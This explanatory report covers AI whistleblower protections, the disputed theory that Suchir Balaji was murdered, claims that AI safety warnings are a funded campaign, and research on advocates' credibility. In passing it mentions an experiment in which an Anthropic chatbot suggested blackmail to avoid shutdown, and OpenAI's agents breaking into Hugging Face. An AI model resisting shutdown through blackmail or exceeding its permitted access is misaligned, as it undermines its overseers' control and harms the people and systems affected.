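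California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, also protects whistleblowers who warn of catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who finds a serious flaw may not be covered.

The main federal proposal is S.1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced on May 15, 2025. It would bar AI companies from punishing workers who report violations of law, security weaknesses or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed before a dispute to keep these cases out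 of court. If the bill had been law in 2024, the Right to Warn signatories could have reported many of their concerns without first identifying a crime.

The bill has had no vote. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists three Republican sponsors, including the populist Josh Hawley, and four Democratic ones. It lists no action since the bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, consider it the proposal's best chance of passing.

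*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one. Filing an amendment doesn't add it to the bill. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

Even then, the law might not have helped the people in these stories. The bill protects reports to federal officials, members of Congress and managers. Balaji took his complaint to a newspaper and his own website after resigning, and the October dispute is about contact with private research groups. The bill would mainly help future employees, by giving them an official they could safely go to first.

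### The copyright case

The copyright concern Balaji raised is still before a court. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers, including the Daily News and The Intercept, have related cases before the same federal judge in New York. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. The judge had not ruled on fair use as of November 2, 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). By then, the publishers' claims covered 10.8 million works.

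OpenAI has powerful support in the New York Times copyright case. The Justice Department told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. On October 30 OpenAI published extracts from 20 friendly filings by librarians, law professors and an investment firm, among others, but left out the filings for the other side. The news organisations argue that the technology companies want to copy whole articles freely, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considers the training itself probably fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

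OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or slightly more than one in a million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This helps OpenAI against the charge that ChatGPT gives users copies of articles. It does much less to answer Balaji's complaint that ChatGPT competes with its sources, because counting matching sentences can't show whether it does.

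The judge's ruling will not show how Balaji died. If OpenAI loses, he will look right about the law, and proponents of the murder story will no doubt cite the ruling. But a company can break copyright law without killing a witness. A win for OpenAI would not rule out a motive either, because a company could fear a witness whose legal theory later fails.

### From a motive to a killing

Much of the murder story rests on the inference that because OpenAI had reason to fear Balaji as a witness, it had him killed. The premise is at least partly true, because Balaji might have been a useful witness for the Times and OpenAI faced potentially enormous damages.

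A killing would also require that somebody at OpenAI knew what Balaji could reveal, thought it dangerous enough to justify murder, and found someone willing to do it. The killer must then have left the apartment locked and no sign of an intruder in the building's records. There is no public evidence for any of these steps, and a stronger motive would not be evidence for them.

Detectives use motive to choose between suspects once they know that a crime took place. In Balaji's case, people dispute whether anyone killed him, so citing OpenAI's motive as proof of murder assumes what it is meant to prove.

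OpenAI also had a motive to silence people other than Balaji. The Times had named several people in its filing, and Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signatories had given the company reasons to want them quiet too. Killing one witness would still have left the publishers able to demand OpenAI's own files in court. They have since continued their case without him, and it is now close to a ruling. A frightened executive might not have foreseen that, but killing Balaji would have been a poor way to stop the lawsuit.

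A more careful version of the argument, based on the documented record, is that a company that threatens people's savings and sends deputies to their homes has shown what it will do to silence them. That record does make some claims about Balaji more plausible. If his family said that OpenAI's lawyers had threatened him, for example, reporters should take it seriously and look for the letters. But contracts, subpoenas and dismissals go through lawyers and personnel departments, and they leave a paper trail. They are also less risky than violence, and a company worried about a witness would normally use them instead.

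Insiders exposed most of this conduct. The equity clause stayed hidden for at least a year, so OpenAI can keep a secret for some time. But the clause became public because people who had seen the documents passed them on, and keeping a murder quiet would require far greater loyalty from everyone who knew.

### Unexplained details

The murder story also presents odd details, such as the hair and the cut wires, as a pattern. A long list can feel like strong evidence even when every item is weak, especially to listeners who assume that an ordinary death would leave nothing unexplained.

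Ordinary deaths leave many details unexplained. Suppose people examine 60 features of a scene, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking strange for some innocent reason. They should expect to find three strange features, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The 60 and the 1 in 20 are invented, and real details are not independent of one another, but motivated people will still find more oddities the longer they search, however the person died.

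Brian Keeley argued in a 1999 paper that conspiracy theories get much of their appeal from "errant data", facts that the official account leaves out or seems to contradict. A theory that explains them all looks better than one that doesn't. Keeley objected that even a true theory should not fit every piece of data, because some of the data will be wrong. A witness misremembers, a clerk copies down the wrong apartment number, or a photograph of some wires gets a misleading caption. A theory that fits all the data has probably treated some of these mistakes as facts.

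Anomalies add up to a pattern when one specific account predicts them and an innocent account doesn't. Nobody has yet offered an account of a killing that meets this test for the details in Balaji's case.

### Denials taken as confirmation

Whether an official denial is evidence of guilt depends on how much more likely it would be if the accusation were true than if it were false. An executive accused of ordering a murder would be about equally likely to deny it whether guilty or innocent, so the denial should not change a listener's opinion. But believers often treat such denials as a sign that there is something to hide.

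Altman's history with the exit agreements doesn't change this. It gives people a reason to trust him less, which makes his denial weaker evidence of innocence, but it doesn't make the denial evidence of guilt. That would require believing that an innocent man in his position would have been less likely to deny the accusation than a guilty one.

The medical examiner's ruling rests on tests that could have contradicted it, so it carries information even if the agency handled the family badly. Someone who distrusts the examiner can look for mistakes in the tests or evidence of tampering. But if they simply treat the ruling as part of the cover-up, no official finding could ever count against the theory.

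### How often would such a death happen by chance?

Balaji died about a month after he criticised OpenAI in public, and many people think the timing was no coincidence. A rough estimate of how often a suicide would follow a complaint by chance alone can start from the assumption that 10,000 Americans a year make a serious complaint against an employer. That number is illustrative, but it is not extravagant. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 fiscal year, though many came from people who were not employees.

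The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the national suicide rate at about 14 per 100,000 people in 2023, and at about 23 for men. If complaining made no difference to the risk, the expected number of suicides within three months of a complaint would be

10,000 × (14 / 100,000) × (3 / 12) = 0.35 a year

or roughly one every three years. The table repeats the sum with other rates.

| Assumed yearly rate per 100,000 | Expected deaths a year within three months of a complaint |
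|---|---|
| 14 (all Americans) | 0.35 |
| 23 (men) | 0.58 |
| 42 (three times the national rate) | 1.05 |

The last row triples the rate because whistleblowers are often in worse mental health than other people. Jean Lennane, an Australian psychiatrist, surveyed 35 whistleblowers for a 1993 article in the British Medical Journal, and 17 had considered suicide. In *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (2019), Peter van der Velden and colleagues found that about half of a small group of Dutch whistleblowers had problems such as anxiety, depression or poor sleep at a clinical level, far more than in the general population. Both studies probably over-represent people whose experience went badly, and neither measured deaths, so tripling the rate is a guess. The research does suggest that a death soon after a complaint need not be either a murder or a pure coincidence, since losing a job,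 friends or a professional identity can contribute to it. It is unknown whether anything like that affected Balaji.

Balaji's death should be compared with all the deaths that would have prompted a similar story, and that group is large. A sceptic could replace the 10,000 with only those who publicly criticise an AI company they have worked for, perhaps 100 people a year. At the national rate, the expected number of deaths would then fall to 0.0035 a year, or one in almost 300 years, and Balaji's would look extraordinary. But people chose that narrow group after they knew who had died, and they would have found a whistleblower's death just as suspicious at a bank or an aircraft maker. When John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, died in March 2024 while giving evidence in his case against the company, many people online assumed that someone had murdered him. Police concluded that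 he had taken his own life. His family later sued Boeing, alleging that its treatment of him had led to his death.

The choice of group can change the answer a hundredfold, so the calculation supports only a modest conclusion. A suicide soon after a complaint is rare for any one person but unsurprising across a large country, so the timing alone is weak evidence of murder. The calculation can't settle any single case, including Balaji's, because a real murder of a whistleblower would produce the same suspicious timing. To tell murder from suicide, investigators need evidence from the apartment, the building and the medical examination.

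## Why are safety advocates themselves accused of a plot?

Populist suspicion of AI companies has spread to the companies' critics. In September 2026 a researcher quit Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Within two days Elon Musk and others were calling the warning an operation by a rich network that wants AI regulated. The network exists, and its two best-known donors invested in Anthropic. But nobody has shown that the donors arranged the warning, or that the people who repeat it don't believe it.

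### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of September 8, Jacob Coxon, then 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model picks up most of its abilities from huge amounts of text. Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026) quotes his accusation that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, 2026).

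Two days later, the posts had reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By September 13 they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that saw them. Still, hardly any warning about AI has been seen so widely.

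Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to paddo, Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon on most points but set out how the company would continue developing AI. Amodei and Coxon therefore disagree mainly about whether a company that sees this danger should keep developing AI.

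Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action, and Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

### Who shared the posts first

The researcher Parker Thayer looked at which accounts had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes, when attention helps decide how widely X's algorithm will show a post. He found that many belonged to "AI doomers", and he traced the groups around them to a few donors who had also invested in AI companies. Ough quotes his conclusion that this was "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Musk answered that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" went back a long time, and that Coxon's thread was only "the match that lit the fire". "Psy op", short for psychological operation, is a military term for an effort to manipulate what a population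 believes.

Thayer may be right about the accounts, but his finding fits an innocent explanation equally well. Someone who fears extinction from AI tends to have friends and followers who fear it too, and they would be the first to see his resignation and the most eager to share it. To show a planned launch, Thayer would need evidence that ordinary enthusiasm doesn't produce, such as messages agreeing on a time or a batch of posts with identical wording.

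Thayer also found the timing suspicious, because Coxon came forward so close to the introduction of what he called the most radical AI bill ever. But Congress had been busy with AI all summer. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative Stanford Review, gives the dates. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents on July 21. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced another AI bill. On July 28, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. A resignation in almost any week that summer would have fallen close to some new proposal.

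Musk's remark also deserves some caution because he owns a company that competes with Anthropic. If shared funding were enough to place someone in the network, he would be in it too. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and in 2023 he signed its letter asking developers to pause work on the most powerful models.

### The publicity firm

The accusation became more serious on September 24, when the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that the public relations firm DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. The firm represents many prominent safety advocates. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the publication's summary on the conservative forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The next day the conservative site RedState published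 its own version, Smith's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026).

The word "receipts" suggests documents, but Pirate Wires' summary attributes the story to unnamed sources. The summary also doesn't give the dates needed to tell whether Coxon misled anyone. He could have truthfully denied having help in the first days, then hired a firm when the requests became too much for one person. If DEY. was already working for him when he denied it, he deceived reporters about something they had good reason to ask about.

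A source whom Pirate Wires describes as having direct knowledge made the more damaging claim that DEY. had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about extinction from AI. If the source is right, the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand. However, Soares regularly gives interviews about AI risk, and a single anonymous source is weak evidence of what the firm knew.

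The warning could be true even if the announcement were planned. Frances Haugen, who took thousands of internal documents from Facebook in 2021, had professional publicity help, but the documents were genuine. Coxon brought no documents, but his main factual claim was about what people inside the companies believe. Hubinger and Amodei, who are in a position to know, largely confirmed it under their own names.

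Safety groups do pay for publicity on a larger scale, and mostly in the open. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that supported online creators and required 60% of their output during the program to deal with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got 1.6 million views from one paid YouTube collaboration, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 in total.

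These payments bring attention, but apparently don't make creators agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The pursuit of views is a worse problem. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, released one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. When the video flopped, he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, which critics reasonably call sensational. He based the change on a detail from deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

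### Coxon's earlier ties to effective altruism

Most versions of the accusation name effective altruism as the group behind the plot. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces this movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Effective altruists use evidence and arithmetic to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some concluded that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else, and many took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought AI could bring great benefits or kill everyone.

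The movement's reputation suffered badly in 2022 when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI and has spent decades trying to build it, argues that Coxon was part of the effective altruism world before he worked on a large language model. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he notes that Coxon was a 2021 fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. He also cites a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor. That figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel concedes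 that it is "online gossip at this point" because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

If Goertzel has the biography right, Coxon was already worried about AI when he joined the companies, and the popular story of a programmer who took a fresh look at his own work and panicked is wrong. But it is harder to argue that he was pretending if he was worried in 2021 and still worried in 2026, and Goertzel himself writes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". The supposed playbook is also public. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, has for years advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

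### Donors who own part of Anthropic

The accusation persuades people largely because of where safety advocates get their money. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, directs most of that giving. It reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it raised its total giving by more than half that year and directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, partly funds another source of grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. According to Ough, they say they were trying to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI.

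AI safety donors fund many of the groups in the news. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood Research, one of the nonprofits that examined the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. So Redwood was investigating OpenAI with money from a funder whose main donor had a stake in OpenAI's closest competitor. OpenAI itself gave Redwood access, and nobody has shown that the researchers slanted their findings. Still, investigators should disclose such ties to readers before a hostile journalist finds them.

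The conflict may grow, because groups that want to slow AI companies down could soon depend on those companies' share prices. Stan reports that a further $40 billion a year in funding depends on two AI companies going public. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* predicts that much of it will pass through effective altruist institutions. The article also says that six grantmakers close to the movement gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. Not all of that went to AI, since effective altruists also fund work on global health and animal welfare.

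Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, makes the most elaborate version of the charge. Bass (2026) says that Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic was worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. These figures are unverified. He argues that this gain pays for more safety groups and more journalism about AI risk. In his account, these frighten the public and so create demand for outside evaluators such as METR, which he says the same donors fund. He says the fear also works as advertising for Anthropic's models, which raises the value of the stake again. He calls the result a machine that "cannot be turned off" and wants Congress to investigate.

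The loop Bass describes requires only that people respond to incentives, not that they meet in secret, so it is more plausible than the operation Thayer describes. Part of Bass's argument is sound, because a group whose budget rises and falls with Anthropic's value has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, whether or not anyone in the group notices.

But he goes too far when he says that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". By his own account, the money comes from a foundation that owns shares, which is a weaker conflict of interest because Anthropic can't cut off the funding. The timing also doesn't fit the claim that Anthropic built the machine, since Open Philanthropy was already funding research on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. The loop could explain why warnings are loud, but that wouldn't show whether they are correct. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for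 his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, even though he had much more to lose than a grant.

Wang cites personal and financial ties to support the claim that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to exploit the summer's events. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the July letter. Encode's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, has had an account on effective altruism's online forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. The other leader, Steven Adler, once worked for the Roots of Progress Institute and donated to a political committee that gets most of its money indirectly from Anthropic.

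Wang has shown that the people behind the letter know one another and share donors, but some of the links are weak. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX had collapsed. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress, so it would be an odd place to train people for a plot to stop it. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks high among the sources of Lieu's and Obernolte's campaign money. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so those totals come from employees and political committees. Neither the donations nor the friendships explain the event that set off the summer's alarm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI helped disclose it, which nobody funded by Anthropic's investors could have arranged.

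Some critics treat association itself as wrongdoing. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares safety researchers to a "censorship industry" that it says grew up around social media. Its evidence includes a researcher's past fellowship at the German Marshall Fund, METR's work with the RAND Corporation (which gets more than half of its money from the federal government), and the fact that METR's chief executive supports open borders. None of this bears on whether METR tests AI models competently, though someone might dislike all of it.

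The left has its own complaint about the money. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruism promised to help distant strangers but increasingly supports its own members. One example is that the fundraising body Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted in the FTX fraud. This is an accusation of insularity and poor judgment, neither of which requires a conspiracy.

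### Humans First and its parent

The populists' own campaign has also faced questions about its funding. Joe Allen, formerly of *War Room*, helped start Humans First, which its organisers call a grassroots group. When Spitfire News asked who paid for it, one organiser said that the Center for AI Safety had incubated it. The center is a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it. Humans First says it has since become independent and has applied for charitable status.

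A suspicious populist could tell this as a story of infiltration in which technology donors fund a safety nonprofit, the nonprofit sets up a campaign fronted by conservatives, and the conservatives' audience never hears who started it. Bannon encouraged that kind of curiosity when he told *War Room* listeners that Allen had been working behind the scenes for months with "major players" in the industry.

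Humans First's public activity doesn't look like that of an industry front. The group asks politicians to refuse money from 11 companies it calls "Big AI", including Anthropic and OpenAI. In Florida it campaigned for a bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with chatbot companions. The organisers who spoke at its New York town hall came from the left, while Allen, who voted for Trump, sat in the back corner. Its staff also answered when a reporter asked them about money. But "grassroots" normally means started by ordinary members, and a group that began inside a well-funded nonprofit should expect objections to the word.

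### Do warnings of extinction help the companies?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that businesses often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A rule can do this when it costs every company roughly the same amount to obey. Suppose a safety licence costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. The large company gains from such a rule even if it dislikes the paperwork.

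In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how moral campaigners can end up serving that interest. American Baptists wanted to ban alcohol sales on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it gave them a day without legal competition. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast safety advocates as the Baptists and company bosses who wanted protection as the bootleggers, and said some of the Baptists were "paid to be doomers".

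In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei replied in a public statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law his company had supported, exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

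Amodei's second point is more convincing because it is about the design of a law, whereas anyone can say they care about start-ups. A company seeking protection from small competitors would have little reason to back a law that exempts those competitors. Other proposals can be tested the same way.

| Proposal | Supporters include | Who would bear most of the cost | Would it protect Anthropic from competitors? |
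|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models | Altman, in 2023 | New companies and developers of open models | Probably |
| Government testing and approval before release | Humans First | Every developer of frontier models | Perhaps, if testing is expensive |
| SB 53's safety reporting rules | Anthropic | Mostly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Hardly |
| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders, the Future of Life Institute | The leading companies | Very little |

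The charge of capture fits licensing well but a ban poorly, because a ban would outlaw what the leading companies are racing to build. A ban might freeze the market with today's leaders on top, but investors who expect superintelligence, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, would lose much of the value of their shares. Soares and others who want a halt are therefore unlikely to be secretly promoting Anthropic.

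People on the left have made a similar argument for years. In 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter by saying that talk of imagined future minds distracts from harms AI companies already cause, such as the exploitation of workers. Critics also told Politico that the Center for AI Safety and similar groups were a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies, a charge the groups disputed. Spitfire News revived the charge after seeing a Washington train carriage full of advertisements for Soares's book. It suggested the ads did little to dispel the theory that predictions of doom are reverse psychology, meant to get the government to let the companies do whatever they say will save humanity. The book, however, calls for an international halt.

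Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who risked his shares rather than promise silence, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he conceded more than most, seeing "a real risk" that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies and hold back from proposals that would hurt them. That seems about right. Shared money and friendships are more likely to make advocates leave out the demands that would hurt Anthropic most than to make them raise the alarm on its behalf. Outsiders can check for such omissions by comparing what each group asks for with what its donors own. Anthropic has said that AI companies, itself included, need more scrutiny.

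### Trump's "hoax" remark

By mid-September the administration was making a cruder version of the accusation. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" intended to "strong arm" the military. His complaint arose from a dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its models.

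Forlini sees the campaign as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it turns into law. The administration feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown would bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares. Effective altruists make a convenient target. In a 2024 survey by the movement's forum, about 70% of them leaned left, 75% were white and 69% were men, with an average age of 32. Some have also argued for open borders. The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public, as a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

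On September 14, six days after Coxon's posts, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the word is closer to Thayer's story than to the ordinary view that people exaggerate the danger. But Trump has used it for years about things he rejects, including climate change and the investigation of his campaign's links with Russia, so it doesn't show that he had Thayer's claim or Sacks's argument in mind.

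### Sincerity and central direction

The charge that the warnings are a trick needs the same kind of proof as the claim that job warnings are a cover for basic income. A leaked message in which a safety researcher laughed at the public's fear would be proof. So far the evidence suggests that the warnings are not a trick. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have secured his stock options. If he had been running a marketing stunt for the company, he could have waited until November to secure them. In an Axios interview cited in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026), he said that he therefore stood to gain nothing if his warning raised Anthropic's value.

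The lost shares don't prove sincerity, because people can also benefit from attention. Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do public work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and 169 million views help him do that. Hubinger's reply is better evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can still be badly wrong. Fear may help to sell a powerful product, but few marketing departments would choose to announce that the company might kill its customers and has no plan to prevent it, especially before a share offering.

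The claim that safety advocates are centrally directed is harder to test, because they do coordinate. They share donors, forums and perhaps a publicity firm, and they organise letters together, as unions, churches and the oil industry do. Central direction would mean that somebody decides what the others say, and evidence of that would be instructions from a donor or grants that depend on a particular message. The nearest thing to that on record is the Berkeley fellowship's 60% rule, which set a subject but not a conclusion.

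The supposed members of the plot also want incompatible things. Amodei intends to keep building AI, and Soares's institute wants a ban that would stop him. Coxon accused a company partly owned by the movement's biggest donors of gambling with human lives, seven weeks before it filed to go public.

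## Does association with these stories cost advocates credibility?

No published study seems to have measured what happens to an AI safety advocate's credibility after they appear with a populist-right host, or after an ally tells a story like the claim that Balaji was murdered. The closest research, on scientists, protest groups and politicians, suggests that speakers who take a political side lose a lot of trust on the other side, while those who only ask for a policy lose little. So far, opponents have mostly attacked safety advocates over their donors and their predictions of extinction, and have made little use of Bannon's or Carlson's beliefs.

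### Judging people by their company

Dislike of one person can spread to whoever is nearby. In a 2003 paper, Michelle Hebl and Laura Mannix had people rate a male job applicant they had seen sitting next to a woman. People rated him lower when the woman was heavy, and it made little difference whether they believed the two knew each other. In 2002, Eva Walther showed that people come to dislike a neutral face after seeing it beside a face they dislike, and that the dislike then spreads to a third face they had seen only with the neutral one.

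The raters in these experiments knew almost nothing else about the people they judged. Someone who sees a ten-second clip of an unfamiliar researcher next to Carlson knows about as little, while someone who has read the researcher's work has more to go on. The association also hurts the researcher only if the viewer dislikes Carlson. Among Carlson's fans, the same process should help his guest.

A closer comparison is a respected source that takes a political side. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read about either the scientific journal Nature's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden or its new visual design. The table shows how much reading about the endorsement changed people's answers, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers normally vary).

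| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Asking for Nature's article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All the losses among Trump supporters are statistically significant, but only the first gain among Biden supporters is. The third row matters because it records a choice and not just an opinion. About 37% of Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for Nature's article on vaccines and new COVID-19 variants, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement barely changed anyone's view of the two candidates.

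Trust fell two to three times as far among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by Nature very unlikely as among those who were sure it had made one. Zhang takes this as a sign that people were learning something new about the journal. An advocate known as a neutral technical expert would therefore have more credibility to lose than an open partisan, and would probably lose most of it the first time they were associated with these stories.

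The largest loss in the table (0.85) is about eight times the corresponding gain (0.11). If that ratio held for an advocate on a partisan show, average trust in the advocate would fall once more than about 11% of the people who heard about the appearance were from the other side (0.85 × 0.11 is roughly equal to 0.11 × 0.89). About 9% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats regularly get news from Carlson's network, so Democrats make up around a tenth of its partisan audience, which is close to that threshold. If the ratio applied here, average trust among the network's regular audience would barely change, and the damage would come from clips that reach everyone else.

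But an endorsement asks people to vote for someone, and a guest on a talk show usually doesn't. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a statement by an invented climate scientist. He lost no measurable credibility by calling for limits on carbon dioxide, and lost some only when he called for more nuclear power plants. An advocate who asks for mandatory testing of AI models is likewise calling for a policy, whereas one who campaigns for the host's favourite candidate is endorsing a politician, as Nature did. Sharing a stage with both Bannon and Bernie Sanders should be safer than appearing with only one of them, because the audience can't easily read it as support for a party, though nobody has tested that.

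### Do extreme allies make moderates look better?

Some activists hope that a more extreme group in the same movement, which sociologists call a "radical flank", will make them look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a group that was either peaceful or willing to damage property and threaten people, and then about a moderate group that was described the same way in both cases.

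Support for the moderate group was about a seventh of a standard deviation higher when the other group used extreme tactics. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more. The effect was small and came almost entirely from tactics, as a group that pursued extreme aims peacefully barely raised support for the moderates. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found a less consistent effect in *The Radical Flank*. A radical flank raised support for moderates in a British sample of 485 people, but in an American sample of 455 it only lowered support for the radicals.

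This finding applies poorly to the populist right. A murder theory is a claim about the world, so it is closer to an extreme agenda than to an extreme tactic. The moderate group in the experiments also stayed separate from the extreme one, whereas safety advocates have signed declarations with Bannon and spoken at the same event. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or become a loss if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same. An advocate might look more sensible in comparison with Carlson, but lose that advantage by appearing with him.

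Heated language can also hurt the people who use it. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. In three experiments, such tactics lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Joe Allen's phrase "algorithmic immigrants" could therefore reduce support for Humans First even among people who have never heard of Balaji.

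### What the stories do to listeners

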